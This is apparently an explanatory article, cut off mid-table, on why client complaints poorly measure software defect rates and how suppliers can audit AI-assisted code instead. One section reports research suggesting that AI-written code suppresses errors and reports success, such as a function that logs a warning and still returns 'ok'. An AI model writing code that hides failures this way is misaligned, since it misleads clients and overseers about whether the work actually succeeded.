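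Most clients who order something new have no such standard. Even when an old program exists, the new one may inherit its bugs of intent. If the clinics' supplier replaced an old reminder system, it could run both systems on the same appointments and compare the messages. This would reveal the missing texts for appointments on the 1st, provided the old system sent them. But if the old system also reminded Monday's patients on Sunday, the messages would match and the comparison would miss the bug.

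## Why do client complaints say little about the defect rate?

A supplier hears about a defect through a complaint only if the client runs into it, notices that something is wrong, blames the software, and reports it. Most defects never lead to a complaint, so a supplier usually gets too few complaints to detect even a doubling of its defect rate. AI may also change how likely a defect is to cause a complaint, in which case complaint counts from before and after its adoption are not comparable.

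### From defect to complaint

The path from defect to complaint can be written as a multiplication:

expected complaints = defects × chance that the client meets the defect × chance of noticing it × chance of blaming the software × chance of reporting it

Each chance covers only the defects that got past the previous step. In this invented example, a supplier delivers 40 defects in one year and 80 in the next:

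| Step | Chance | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects delivered | | 40 | 80 |
| The client meets the defect | 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
| The client notices that something is wrong | 0.6 | 12 | 24 |
| The client blames the software | 0.7 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| The client reports it | 0.3 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The four chances multiply to 0.063, so the reporting rate, the share of delivered defects that lead to a client complaint, is 6.3%.

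The clinics' missing reminders could go unreported at any of these steps. A clinic with no appointments on the 1st isn't affected by the defect. Patients who get no text don't know that one was due. A receptionist who sees three empty slots that morning may assume the patients forgot, and one who suspects the software may just phone the patients next time instead of complaining.

Doubling the defects doubles the expected complaints only if the four chances stay the same. If clients become half as likely to report what they notice, the fourth chance falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and 80 defects lead to the same 2.5 expected complaints as 40 did.

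The model leaves out complaints that weren't caused by defects, and there can be many. At Avaya, which makes business telephone systems, fewer than 1% of customers' service requests turned out to be software defects after support staff and developers had screened them (Hackbarth, Mockus and colleagues, 2014, *Customer Quality Improvement of Software Systems*). The other requests can hide a real change in the number of defects. If the supplier in the example also gets ten complaints a year about forgotten passwords and slow internet connections, its total rises by only 20%, from 12.5 to 15, when its defects double.

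### How many complaints would reveal a doubling?

Chance also affects the count. If each defect has a small, independent chance of causing a complaint, the number of complaints roughly follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, then:

probability of exactly k complaints = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

For the year with 80 defects, λ is 5.04, and the probabilities of zero, one and two complaints are 0.6%, 3.3% and 8.2%. The supplier therefore has about a 12% chance of getting two complaints or fewer, which would be typical of a year with 40 defects. There is about a 23% chance that the year with 80 defects brings no more complaints than the year with 40.

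To work out how many complaints would be enough, suppose the two periods have equal exposure, meaning that equally many clients use the same amount of new software for the same time. If nothing has changed, each complaint is equally likely to come from either period. If the defect rate has doubled, two thirds of the complaints should come from the later one. Suppose the supplier wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The total number of complaints it needs is then about:

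[(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) ÷ (2/3 − 1/2)]² ≈ 68

That is about 23 complaints in the earlier period and 45 in the later one. At 2.5 complaints a year, the supplier would need nine years of records from before it adopted AI. To detect a 50% increase, roughly what two of the studies of follow-up fixes found, it would need nearly 80 complaints in the earlier period, and about 430 to detect a 20% increase.

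Even these figures are optimistic, because complaints aren't really independent. One client may report every minor defect while another never writes, so gaining or losing a single client who reports often can change the total more than doubling the defect rate would.

### Defects that rarely show

The best-known evidence on how often users meet defects comes from a 1984 study by Edward Adams of failures in nine widely used IBM products. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, reprint the data, which group defects by how long one user would typically wait for each to cause a failure:

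| Average use before the defect causes a failure | Share of defects | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two groups of defects that cause failures least often contain 61.6% of the defects but account for only 2.9% of the failures, while the two groups that cause failures most often contain 1.4% of the defects and account for 53.7% of the failures. A supplier could therefore remove well over half of its defects with its clients barely noticing, or halve its failures by repairing about one defect in seventy, provided it chose those that cause the most failures.

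If failures occur at random, these figures imply that 1,000 installations running for a year would together encounter about 55% of the defects, and a single installation less than 1%. The model's chance of 0.5 therefore suits a product with many users but may be much too high for software that one client ordered for itself.

The IBM products were mature, though, and new custom software probably has more defects that show quickly. Both of the clinics' bugs would appear within weeks. On the other hand, defects that nobody ever ran into can't be in the table, so the true share of very rare ones was higher still. Newer data would help, but most published data on faults include no measure of how much people used the software, as Derek Jones (2020) points out in *What do we know about software reliability?*

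Defect counts from before delivery don't solve this problem. Fenton and Neil (1999) discuss in *Software metrics* two releases of a large commercial system in which almost all the faults found in testing were in modules that then had almost no faults in use. Testers had probably examined those modules thoroughly and hardly touched others. Similarly, Mockus and Weiss (2008) found in *Interval Quality* that, across six releases of a telecommunications system, customers were less likely to see a failure in releases with a higher defect density. If defects found by testers and failures seen by customers can move in opposite directions, a fall in complaints isn't good evidence that developers are writing better code.

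### Clients who stay silent

Many customers who notice a problem don't tell the provider. *Consumer Complaint Behavior in Multiple Countries* (Goodman and Hatanaka, 2017) surveyed customers of a Japanese utility, an American financial company and a Bolivian telecoms company. Only 22% to 41% had complained about their most serious problem. The rest usually said that complaining would do no good, that it was too much trouble, or that they feared a conflict. The 0.3 in the model is near the middle of this range.

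They have some reason to be sceptical about complaining. In all three surveys, fewer than 44% of those who complained were satisfied with the outcome. Customer Care Measurement & Consulting's *The White House Study* reports that complainers in the United States in the mid-1970s got a satisfactory solution to only 23% of their most serious problems.

A software client is in some ways more like a lawyer's client than a telephone customer, since both pay a professional for work they can't easily judge. Berggren (2022), in *Silent sufferers*, a review for the regulator of legal services in England and Wales, cites three surveys in which 26%, 35% and 37% of dissatisfied legal clients took no action. A larger share of Goodman and Hatanaka's customers stayed silent. The review's figures for consumers in general are even lower, at 11% in the UK and 23% in the EU. Surveys may differ this much partly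 because they ask different questions, and "action" can include more than a complaint to the provider.

If about 65% of software clients report the problems they blame on the software, as these legal surveys might suggest, the 40 defects in the example would lead to 5.5 complaints and the 80 defects to 10.9. That is still far below the 23 and 45 that a reliable comparison needs. The surveys also cover only people who knew they were dissatisfied, so they leave out clients who never noticed the error in a contract or the missing text message.

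The reasons clients stay silent also affect some defects more than others. People complain less when they consider a problem trivial, see the provider as aloof or unresponsive, or have little confidence in their own knowledge. A clinic manager who feels unsure with computers may report that the booking page won't open but not that a monthly total looks slightly odd.

Clients who don't complain may also be loyal. *Silent Voices*, a study of 177 people who hadn't complained about poor service in restaurants, car repair or medicine, distinguishes those who stay quiet out of loyalty from those who have stopped caring. Customers with a stronger emotional bond were more likely to be in the loyal group. A supplier may therefore hear little from its most devoted clients as well as from those about to leave.

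All of this research concerns individuals. Goodman and Hatanaka list how businesses behave towards other businesses as a subject for future research. A business may report defects more often than an individual because it has a contract and a named contact at the supplier, or less often because the person who meets the defect has to persuade a manager that it is worth raising. Nobody has published a reliable reporting rate for software clients.

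### Where does "96% never complain" come from?

Articles on customer service often claim that only 4% of unhappy customers complain. Toister Solutions' *Are Bogus Customer Service Stories Hurting Your Cred?* tried to trace that figure and found a blog that cited another blog.

The 96% figure likely comes from *Consumer Relation Facts for Business*, a fact sheet from the US Office of Consumer Affairs. It credits the research firm TARP with the finding that for every complaint to headquarters, another 26 consumers have problems. One in 27 is 3.7%, which leaves about 96% who didn't complain to headquarters. That group would include customers who complained to a shop assistant or a local branch.

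People now cite the two versions as if they were independent. Platform1's *Customer Complaints and the Silent Majority* lists the 96% figure and the figure of 26 other unhappy customers one after the other, with a different source for each.

No single ratio of customers with problems to customers who complain fits every company. John Goodman, then TARP's vice chairman, wrote in *Common Assumptions That Are Barriers to Service Improvement* (2009) that there can be 200 customers with a problem for every one who contacts headquarters or a free phone line, and in a few cases 2,000. A supplier couldn't reliably estimate its defects by multiplying its complaints by 27, because that figure comes from different businesses and a different kind of complaint, and is based on customers instead of defects.

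### A bug that every paying customer could see

In March 2026, the website for Anthropic's AI model Claude had a bug that should have been easy to notice, described in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026). When paying customers opened the page, they began typing in a text box, but about a second later their subscription details finished loading and the page erased what they had typed. This happened on every visit, and Orosz estimates that it affected easily millions of people.

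Orosz complained about a bug on social media, the complaint went somewhat viral, and three days later the bug was gone. Orosz asks how long it would have lasted if nobody had complained.

Nearly every customer encountered this defect, and those who typed quickly almost certainly noticed it. But some may have blamed a slow connection, and retyping two words takes less effort than reporting a bug. We don't know how many people had written to Anthropic before. The company may have received reports and given them low priority until someone with a large audience complained. The story also doesn't show that AI caused the bug, although Orosz notes that Claude Code was writing about 80% of Anthropic's code at the time. It does show that a defect can affect a huge number of people without an effective complaint, even at a company whose customers are unusually comfortable with software.

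### What can two reported defects prove?

A low count of reported defects doesn't show that developers made few mistakes, because testing may have caught most of them before release. *Algorithm-driven Development* (Jawish, Evrard and colleagues, 2026), which is not about AI, describes a project at the French software company Dassault Systèmes. The team drew a flowchart of each feature's logic and derived its tests from the chart. In a program of 22,444 lines, in-house testing found 110 defects (4.9 per thousand lines), and reports after release revealed only two more (0.089 per thousand lines).

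The researchers call the second figure descriptive rather than statistically robust because it depends on two events. Two reports are compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 reports per project (the exact 95% confidence interval), a 30-fold range. A project would get two or more reports only 2.5% of the time if the average were at the lower limit, and two or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper limit. Per thousand lines of code, the interval is 0.011 to 0.32 reports.

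If an identical team had built the same program with AI, that program would need at least ten reports for the difference from two to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance could still reasonably explain nine reports, more than four times as many as two.

The interval also covers only the defects that lead to reports. If the reporting rate were 6.3%, as in the invented example, two reports would be compatible with about 4 to 115 delivered defects. Receiving no reports wouldn't rule out a large number of defects either, because at that rate 40 delivered defects would produce no reports about 8% of the time.

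Both reported defects came from situations missing from the flowcharts. One was a rare combination of conditions, and the other was a configuration problem that the team couldn't reproduce in its test environment. The tests came from the same flowcharts, so they could have missed other defects of this kind. Only users could find those, and the team wouldn't know about them unless users reported them.

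A different result from the same team is more convincing. The team moved more than 3,000 companies' platforms to a new cloud service without any problems in production. The same code ran thousands of times, the team checked reports on each migration's progress, and users got a message inviting them to report any issues. If problems had affected even one migration in 500, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 would have been about 0.2%. A lack of complaints is much stronger evidence of few defects when many people have used the software and been asked to report problems.

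### Why the bias can shift when AI comes in

A supplier doesn't need to know its reporting rate to compare two periods, as long as the rate stays the same:

complaints after ÷ complaints before = (defects after ÷ defects before) × (reporting rate after ÷ reporting rate before)

If 6.3% of defects lead to complaints in both periods, the last term is 1, and with enough complaints the supplier could compare the counts directly. Adopting AI may change that term in several ways.

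Clients might encounter a smaller share of the defects. When features take less work to build, a supplier may add some that few people use, and defects in those features can stay hidden for years. Clients might also be quicker or slower to blame the software. Someone who has just learned that the supplier uses AI may suspect an AI error whenever a result looks odd, even if the result is correct.

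AI can make clients more or less likely to report defects. One of the main reasons clients stay silent is that they think complaining does no good, so they may write more often once they see that an AI agent helps the supplier fix things within hours. Complaints would then rise because the service improved. But the supplier may also use AI for customer support. According to Chain Drug Review's *Customers are angrier than ever new survey shows*, 45% of US consumers now complain mainly by email, chat or social media and 33% by phone, and many companies direct complaints to chatbots. If a chatbot suggests restarting the program and the client gives up, the developers never hear about the defect.

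Goodman warned in 2009 that fewer complaints often mean customers have given up. TARP had seen complaint rates fall significantly over three years as more people said complaining wouldn't help. A supplier that adopted AI during such a period would see fewer complaints and might credit the AI.

### Does AI code fail quietly?

The reporting rate would also fall if defects in AI code were harder to notice. When a program can't save a form, it may stop with an error message, which the client will probably report. But it may instead display "saved", and the client may not find out about the failure until somebody needs the form.

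Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, argues that AI code tends to fail without a visible error. People who rate a model's answers during training may give a lower rating to a program that crashes than to one that returns a wrong result, so the model may learn to avoid visible failures. In Parris's example of typical AI code, a function that fails to store some data writes a warning in a log and still returns "ok". Similarly, the clinics' software could list a reminder as sent when the text-message company has rejected it.

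To test the idea, Parris built a scanner with 15 checks, 13 of them automatic, for patterns that can hide a failure. Parris ran it on 955 files from AI-assisted changes and 955 human-written files of similar size in the same languages.

| | AI | Human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity findings per file | 0.435 | 0.242 | 1.80 |
| In JavaScript | 0.682 | 0.367 | 1.86 |
| In Python | 0.293 | 0.129 | 2.27 |
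| In TypeScript | 0.319 | 0.224 | 1.42 |
| Failed checks for absorbed errors | 263 | 185 | 1.42 |
| Failed checks for unsupervised background tasks | 80 | 96 | 0.83 |

The two groups differed most in absorbed errors, where the code catches an error and continues without passing it on. This fits the hypothesis better than a general excess of warnings would. The groups were about level on several other checks, including one for results that don't distinguish "nothing found" from "the search failed".

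The ratio of 1.80 doesn't necessarily mean "80% more quiet failures". Parris proposed the hypothesis, designed the checks around it and wrote the rules that decide which findings are severe. Some flagged code is deliberate and sensible, such as code that still shows a shop's page when its product recommendations can't load. The comparison was also observational and didn't match files by purpose, even though code that calls many outside services needs more error handling than code that adds up prices.

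The result may depend heavily on which files were sampled. The AI files came from 135 repositories and the human files from 279, so the habits of a few projects could affect the AI results more. In an earlier pilot with 300 files per group, AI and human Python were about equal, but in the later sample Python had the largest ratio. One human file in the pilot accounted for 22 of the 32 severe findings in human TypeScript.

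CodeRabbit's reviewers found nearly twice as many gaps in error handling in AI-assisted pull requests as in others. This only loosely supports the claim that AI-generated code fails quietly, because missing error handling often makes a program crash. Parris's suggested cause is also untested. Testing it would require comparing models before and after training on human ratings, which Parris leaves to future research.

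Some evidence suggests that AI code suppresses errors more often, but none yet shows that clients notice fewer of its failures. Even a moderate effect of this kind would distort the complaint count. If AI doubled the defects in the example to 80 and lowered the chance of noticing one from 0.6 to 0.4, expected complaints would rise by only about a third, from 2.5 to 3.4.

### Security flaws, delays and fast repairs

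Clients are especially unlikely to report security flaws, because the software works properly for anyone who uses it as intended. Normal use of the web service in the O'Reilly article, for example, would never reveal that users could delete one another's data. Clients may not complain about such a flaw for two years, then all complain on the same day after an attack. On Improta and colleagues' difficult tasks, security warnings appeared in a larger share of Claude's functions than of the human-written ones, while ordinary defect warnings appeared in about the same share of each. If that pattern holds in delivered software, AI adds the kind of defect that clients are unlikely to report.

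Other complaints arrive late. Suppose a supplier delivers new code steadily, complaints come on average six months after delivery, and the defect rate doubles on the day the supplier adopts AI. At first, nearly all complaints concern the old code. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, the complaint rate will be 39% above its old level after three months, 63% after six and 86% after a year. A manager who checks after three months would see less than half of the change, even with no random variation.

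Growing output, by contrast, raises the number of complaints. At Avaya, the number of defects that customers found rose linearly with the number of installed systems, across 272,000 installations and upgrades. Hackbarth and colleagues conclude that this number measures how widely a product is used rather than how likely a customer is to be affected. If a supplier's complaints stay level while AI doubles its output, each feature may have become better, or clients may not be using half of the new features yet.

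Faster repairs reduce complaints without reducing defects. For example, a defect that affects many clients might bring one complaint at first and then another every two days until the supplier fixes it. A ten-day repair would allow about six complaints, and a one-day repair would allow one or two. A supplier whose agents prepare fixes overnight could therefore deliver three times as many such defects and still get fewer complaints. Mockus and Weiss found that a software organisation can offset differences in defect density between releases by putting more people on urgent repairs and by changing how quickly it rolls out a release. Clients benefit from this, so the lower count reflects a real improvement in service, even though the code is no better.

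### Why are bugs of intent harder to see in the complaints?

Logic bugs and bugs of intent go unreported for different reasons. A client may rarely encounter a logic bug. The clinics' fault with the 1st of the month, for example, shows at most once a month. Clients often encounter a bug of intent early because it affects ordinary use, as with the clinics' Sunday reminders, which go out every weekend. But software that consistently does something unwanted doesn't look broken. A clinic may conclude that such systems work this way, or reread the original brief, see that it never mentioned weekends, and decide that the mistake was its own.

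Clients may be reluctant to complain at all when software doesn't do what they meant. Goodman found that people complain more readily about billing than about feeling misled, although feeling misled damages their loyalty more. It is easier to prove that an invoice is wrong than to argue that the supplier should have known what you meant.

If the client does write, the supplier still has to classify the message as a defect report or a change request. "Please send Monday's reminders on Friday" may report a defect, but it reads like a request for a new feature. Many contracts require the supplier to repair defects for free but let it charge for changes, so the supplier has a reason to record a change request and the client has a reason to call it a defect. They can disagree honestly, since the brief may support both views.

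Records of this kind are unreliable even where no money is at stake. Shape of Code's *Programming using genetic algorithms* describes a study in which researchers read more than 7,000 issue reports on large Java programs and found 42.6% of them in the wrong category. Some reports filed as faults were requests for improvements. Filing a bug of intent as a change request is the opposite error, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many such bugs are among a supplier's change requests. It does show that people often disagree about what counts as a fault. Avaya avoided the problem by limiting its measure to serious defects and leaving out whether a product did what customers expected, so the measure doesn't cover bugs of intent.

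Invented chances show what this can do to a supplier's figures:

| | Logic bug | Bug of intent |
|---|---|---|
| The client meets it | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| The client notices it | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| The client blames the software | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The client reports it | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The supplier records it as a defect | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Share that reaches the defect records | 6.5% | 3.4% |

Before adopting AI, the supplier delivers 100 logic bugs and 100 bugs of intent, and records about ten defects from complaints. Suppose AI then halves the logic bugs to 50 and doubles the bugs of intent to 200. Clients now receive 250 bugs instead of 200, and most of them are bugs of intent, but the supplier still records about ten defects. Nobody knows whether AI has this effect. If it did, a supplier that counted only recorded defects could not detect it.

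### What complaints are good for

Complaints are still the best unsolicited evidence a supplier gets on some points. A complaint can prove that a defect exists, although complaints can't show how many others there are. Clients are also more likely to complain about the defects that cause the most failures, since a defect that appears every week has many more chances to annoy somebody than one that appears once in 5,000 years. A supplier deciding what to repair first can learn more from its complaints than from a list of analyser warnings.

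Client complaints matter most for intent errors, because only the client knows what it wanted. For example, when a clinic writes that its front desk can't fill Monday's cancelled slots on a Sunday evening, it gives the developers the missing requirement and the reason for it.

Shore's *Beyond Defects* makes a similar distinction. Defects more often reflect how well developers designed the code than how well the product suits its market. A team looking for patterns in its defect list should also watch for complaints about features that work properly. To find those complaints, the supplier has to keep the client's own words and read the client's change requests as well as its bug reports. A request to "change" something the client wanted from the start counts as a bug of intent, whoever pays for the work.

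Reading complaints this way gives the supplier examples of misunderstandings but doesn't show how common they are. To estimate that, the supplier would also have to hear from clients who never complained, for instance by asking a random sample of them, as Goodman recommends.

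## How can a supplier find out whether AI has changed its defect rate?

The most dependable way is a blind audit. The supplier draws a random sample of the changes it delivered with and without AI, and reviewers search them for defects without knowing which used AI. The audit needs about 435 changes per group to tell a 5% share of defective changes from a 10% share, which is more than many small suppliers deliver in a year. A smaller audit can still reveal a very large difference and show what kinds of mistake reach clients. Automatic failure reports are a useful supplement because they don't depend on a client deciding to complain, but they mainly catch crashes.

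### A blind audit, step by step

The supplier first writes down what counts as a defect and which unit it will use to calculate the rate. A workable unit is the delivered change, meaning all the work done for one client request, however many pull requests it took. A change is defective if the delivered version contained at least one logic bug or bug of intent. The supplier should settle these rules before anyone looks at the code and then apply them to every change. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) did something similar in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, which tested AI reviewers on 90 patches for Django, a web framework. They agreed on seven written rules for deciding which patches were wrong, then rechecked all 90 labels and changed eleven. If they had rechecked only the patches where a reviewer disagreed with the label, the corrections could only have made the reviewers look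 better.

Next, developers record how much AI they used as they finish each change, because the code itself doesn't reliably show this. A simple scale would be none, autocompletion, AI drafts that the developer edited, and work done mostly by an agent. The record should include the model's version and who reviewed the change. It should also include the developer's request to the AI and any written plan, since assessors will need evidence of what the developer meant.

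The supplier then draws a random sample of changes from each group, using a complete list of deliveries. It shouldn't let developers nominate changes or start from the ones clients complained about. Assessors need the version the client received. Otherwise, an older change may look better only because colleagues have had longer to repair it.

Before the assessors start, a colleague removes names, dates and AI signatures and runs all the code through the same formatting tool. The assessors get the client's original request and a working copy of the software. They may still recognise the style of AI code, so the supplier should ask them at the end to guess where each change came from. If they guess much better than chance, the audit wasn't blind.

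Assessors shouldn't see the AI's own explanation of its code at this stage. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements of what must be true at some point in a program. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Poor explanations made them less accurate and more confident.

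Finally, the assessors use the saved request or plan to tell logic bugs from bugs of intent. For a suspected bug of intent, the supplier asks the client about a concrete case, such as whether, at the time the shop was delivered, an order of 90 euros before tax should have had the discount. The supplier should also show the client examples from a random selection of the sampled changes in which the assessors found nothing wrong, because the assessors may share the developer's misunderstanding. The client shouldn't know which changes involved AI either.

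A supplier often can't settle these cases from documents alone. Shen and colleagues counted 55 patches as wrong, but for 32 of them the problem description may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked.

### How many changes does it take?

If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of defective changes and p is their average, the number needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

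The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Shares of defective changes to tell apart | Changes needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 7.5% | 1,471 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 5% and 15% | 141 |
| 5% and 20% | 76 |

These numbers are correct only if assessors find every defect. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, cite a literature review in which inspections found on average 57% of the defects in code and design documents. If assessors recognise only 57% of defective changes, the supplier will measure true shares of 5% and 10% as 2.9% and 5.7%, and will need about 790 changes per group instead of 435.

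A supplier that can audit only 100 changes per group has about a 27% chance of detecting a doubling of the defect rate from 5% to 10%. If it finds 5 defective changes in the group without AI and 10 in the group with AI, the difference is 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +12. AI might have slightly lowered the defect rate or more than tripled it, so the supplier can't conclude from this that AI made no difference.

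With 76 changes per group, a small supplier would probably still notice a rise in the defect rate from 5% to 20%. It can also estimate its overall rate from a random sample. If 8 of 100 sampled changes are defective, the true share is probably between about 4% and 15%. Several small suppliers could also pool their audits if they used the same rules.

The most useful result may come from examining each defect. If most of the intent errors came from requests that nobody clarified, the supplier can change how it takes orders without knowing whether AI made the problem worse.

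### Can AI models do the assessing?

AI assessors would be much cheaper than people. Shen and colleagues ran 810 reviews with three Claude models at three effort levels for about $33 in model fees. But the reviewer accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every setting.

False alarms are just as damaging to an estimate of the defect rate. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had an AI auditor read short Python functions, all of which had passed the tests the auditor could see. After eight readings, it had flagged 30% of the functions that failed hidden tests and 16% of those that passed them. If a supplier's assessor performed the same way, the share of changes it flagged would be:

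- with 5% defective: 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 16% = 16.7%
- with 10% defective: 0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 16% = 17.4%

A doubling of the defect rate would therefore raise the share of flagged changes by less than one percentage point.

If the supplier knows both error rates, it can correct for them with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) builds on their method:

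true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For the first case, this gives (16.7 − 16) ÷ (30 − 16) = 5%, which is the correct rate. But dividing by 0.14 makes any error in the flagged share about seven times as large. With 435 changes, the standard error of the flagged share is about 1.8 percentage points, and after the correction it is about 13 points. The result would be too imprecise to tell 5% from 10%.

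Dong's functions are a hard test because the obvious defects had already been removed, though the same is true of software that has passed a supplier's own tests. Some apparent false alarms may also be real defects. In another of Dong's experiments, the auditor flagged 12 of 74 scientific results that were supposed to be free of faults, and 8 of those flags were for real mistakes in how the test material had been prepared. AI assessors are therefore more useful for suggesting problems for people to check than for counting defects.

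### Estimating the defects that nobody found

Two assessors who work separately can also estimate how many defects they both missed, using a method from biology called capture–recapture. Researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then estimate the population from the share of marked animals in a second catch.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 defects in a release, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the defects on the first reviewer's list. If that reviewer found half of all the defects, the 15 are half of the total:

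estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together they have found 25 different defects (20 + 15 − 10), so about 5 remain unseen. This estimate is rough because the counts are small. Based on their simulations, El-Emam and Laitenberger favoured Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small samples. It gives an estimated total of 29.5 defects, with a 95% interval of about 23 to 36, so between 0 and about 11 may remain unseen.

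The method assumes that the reviewers are independent, meaning that the second reviewer is no more likely to find a defect the first found than one the first missed. Two copies of one AI model are not independent because they tend to notice and overlook the same things. Suppose the software has 40 defects and each reviewer finds 20. Independent reviewers would have about 10 of these in common, and the estimate would be 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40. Two copies of a model might have 18 in common, which gives 20 × 20 ÷ 18, or about 22. Together they would have found 22 different defects, so the supplier would conclude that none were left, when in fact 18 were.

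Repeated runs of the same model can find mostly the same flaws and miss the same ones. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had Claude models search small web applications five times for security flaws that a scanner from Snyk, their employer, had already identified. Of the 158 matches between a model's findings and the scanner's, 134 recurred in all five runs. In the largest application, one model got the same score every time and missed every flaw of one type, which lets attackers reach files they shouldn't, so repeating the search did not reveal those flaws. The models' reports that did not match the scanner's findings varied much more, and half of them appeared in only one run.

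Using a different model helps, but not enough to make the estimate reliable. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in Python code, tutorials and presentation scripts. A Claude model found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Capture–recapture would put the total at 56 × 64 ÷ 35, or about 102, leaving 17 errors that neither model found. The actual number that neither found was 65. Song matched findings to errors automatically and didn't check the matches by hand, so the counts are approximate.

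Different models miss some of the same defects, partly because some defects are hard for all of them. In Dong's experiment, models from six families read the 110 faulty functions a total of forty times and never flagged 32 of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine AI judges were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones, although they were classifying text, not reviewing code.

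A model can misread a task the same way repeatedly. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave GPT-5 fifty programming tasks five times each. On 19 of them, it submitted a patch every time and every patch failed, often with much the same wrong fix. If a supplier uses the same model to write code and assess it, the model may repeat its misreading when it assesses the code, which would make the AI-assisted group look better than it is.

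Two human reviewers aren't fully independent either, since both are more likely to find the easy defects. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method is accurate enough and the estimates are substantially too low. A supplier can reduce the problem by choosing one reviewer who is a developer and another who knows the client's work, but the true number of defects will probably still be higher than the estimate.

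### Automatic failure reports

A program can also report its own crashes to the supplier, usually after asking the user's permission. The report records where in the code the program stopped and part of what was in its memory. The supplier then learns about the crash even if the client never complains.

Microsoft has collected such reports since 1999. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* describes its system, which ran on about a billion computers and grouped reports that probably had the same cause. The Windows Vista team fixed 5,000 bugs that the system found in test versions after extensive static analysis had missed them. Across several Microsoft products, programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to fix a bug reported automatically as one reported by a person, because the automatic report showed what was happening inside the program.

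The number of reports is still a poor defect count, because a few bugs can cause most of the reports. The system that sorts reports into groups also makes errors. In a preview of Office 2010, it may have put up to 37% of reports in the wrong group by splitting single bugs across several groups. It put up to 14% of a year's reports on crashes in the core of Windows in the wrong group by combining different bugs.

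Mozilla engineer gabrielesvelto estimates that faulty hardware causes up to 10% of Firefox crashes. Mozilla received about 470,000 crash reports in one week, but the real number of crashes was several times higher because users have to opt in to reporting.

Users may also report a larger share of crashes when crashes are more frequent. *Examining User Involvement in Continuous Software Development* surveyed 308 people. Of those who rarely saw a request to send an error report, 19% said they sent one very frequently or always, compared with 80% of those who saw the request all the time. If the same people become more willing to send reports as crashes increase, the rise in reports will overstate the rise in crashes.

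The share of defects that crash reports capture depends on the kind of software. Crashes made up 65% of the bugs in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025), which covers programs that run AI models, but 28% of user-submitted bug reports in *An Empirical Investigation into the Reproduction of Bug Reports for Android Apps* (2023). In *What we can learn from how programmers debug their code* (2021), which covers mostly commercial software, most bugs showed up as incorrect behaviour. If AI code hides errors more often, as Parris argues, adopting AI could even reduce crash reports while defects increased.

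This method cannot detect bugs of intent. In Microsoft's system, an error is an event in which the program behaves differently from what the programmer intended, but a program with a bug of intent behaves exactly as the programmer intended. The online shop's computer would therefore not report that a 90-euro order got a discount.

### Forming the two groups

Even a perfect audit may find more defects in AI-assisted changes simply because developers use AI for harder tasks. The supplier can prevent this by randomly deciding, for each new task, whether the developer may use AI, which on average spreads hard tasks and careful developers evenly between the two groups. The supplier needs to describe each task before the random assignment and keep it in its assigned group even if the developer breaks the rule. Otherwise, developers could move the hardest tasks out of the no-AI group by using AI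 on them, which would make that group look better.

Random assignment is disruptive because some clients have to wait for handwritten work and developers may resent losing their tools. It also can't fully separate the groups when new handwritten code builds on older AI code. A supplier that now wants everyone to use AI could randomly assign two ways of using it, such as agents and autocompletion. That wouldn't show how AI has affected its defect rate overall, but it could help the supplier choose between them.

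Staggered introduction is easier if the supplier plans to give every team a new tool anyway. Teams start in different months, in a random order, and the supplier compares the change in each team's defect rate with the change in teams still waiting (a difference-in-differences comparison). The main weakness is the small number of teams. Four teams can start in 24 different orders, so even the most striking result would have a 1 in 24 chance (about 4%) of arising from the random order alone. With three teams, the chance would be 1 in 6.

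Changes by the same team also tend to resemble each other, so 435 changes per group may not be enough when whole teams switch at once. If each team contributes 50 changes and the correlation between changes within a team is 0.02, the required number roughly doubles (1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98), to about 860 per group.

A before-and-after comparison is the cheapest design and may be the only one available to a supplier that already uses AI everywhere. The result also reflects everything else that changed in the meantime, but the supplier can at least assess old and new code in the same way. Old code is still in the version history, so the same assessors can check code changes from before and after adoption in a mixed order, under the same rules. Intent errors will be harder to judge in the older changes, because clients may not remember what they wanted several years ago.

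Most suppliers will need to combine several measures. The costs below are rough, and the audit figure assumes 870 changes, with two people each spending an hour per change.

| Measure | Detects | Misses | Cost |
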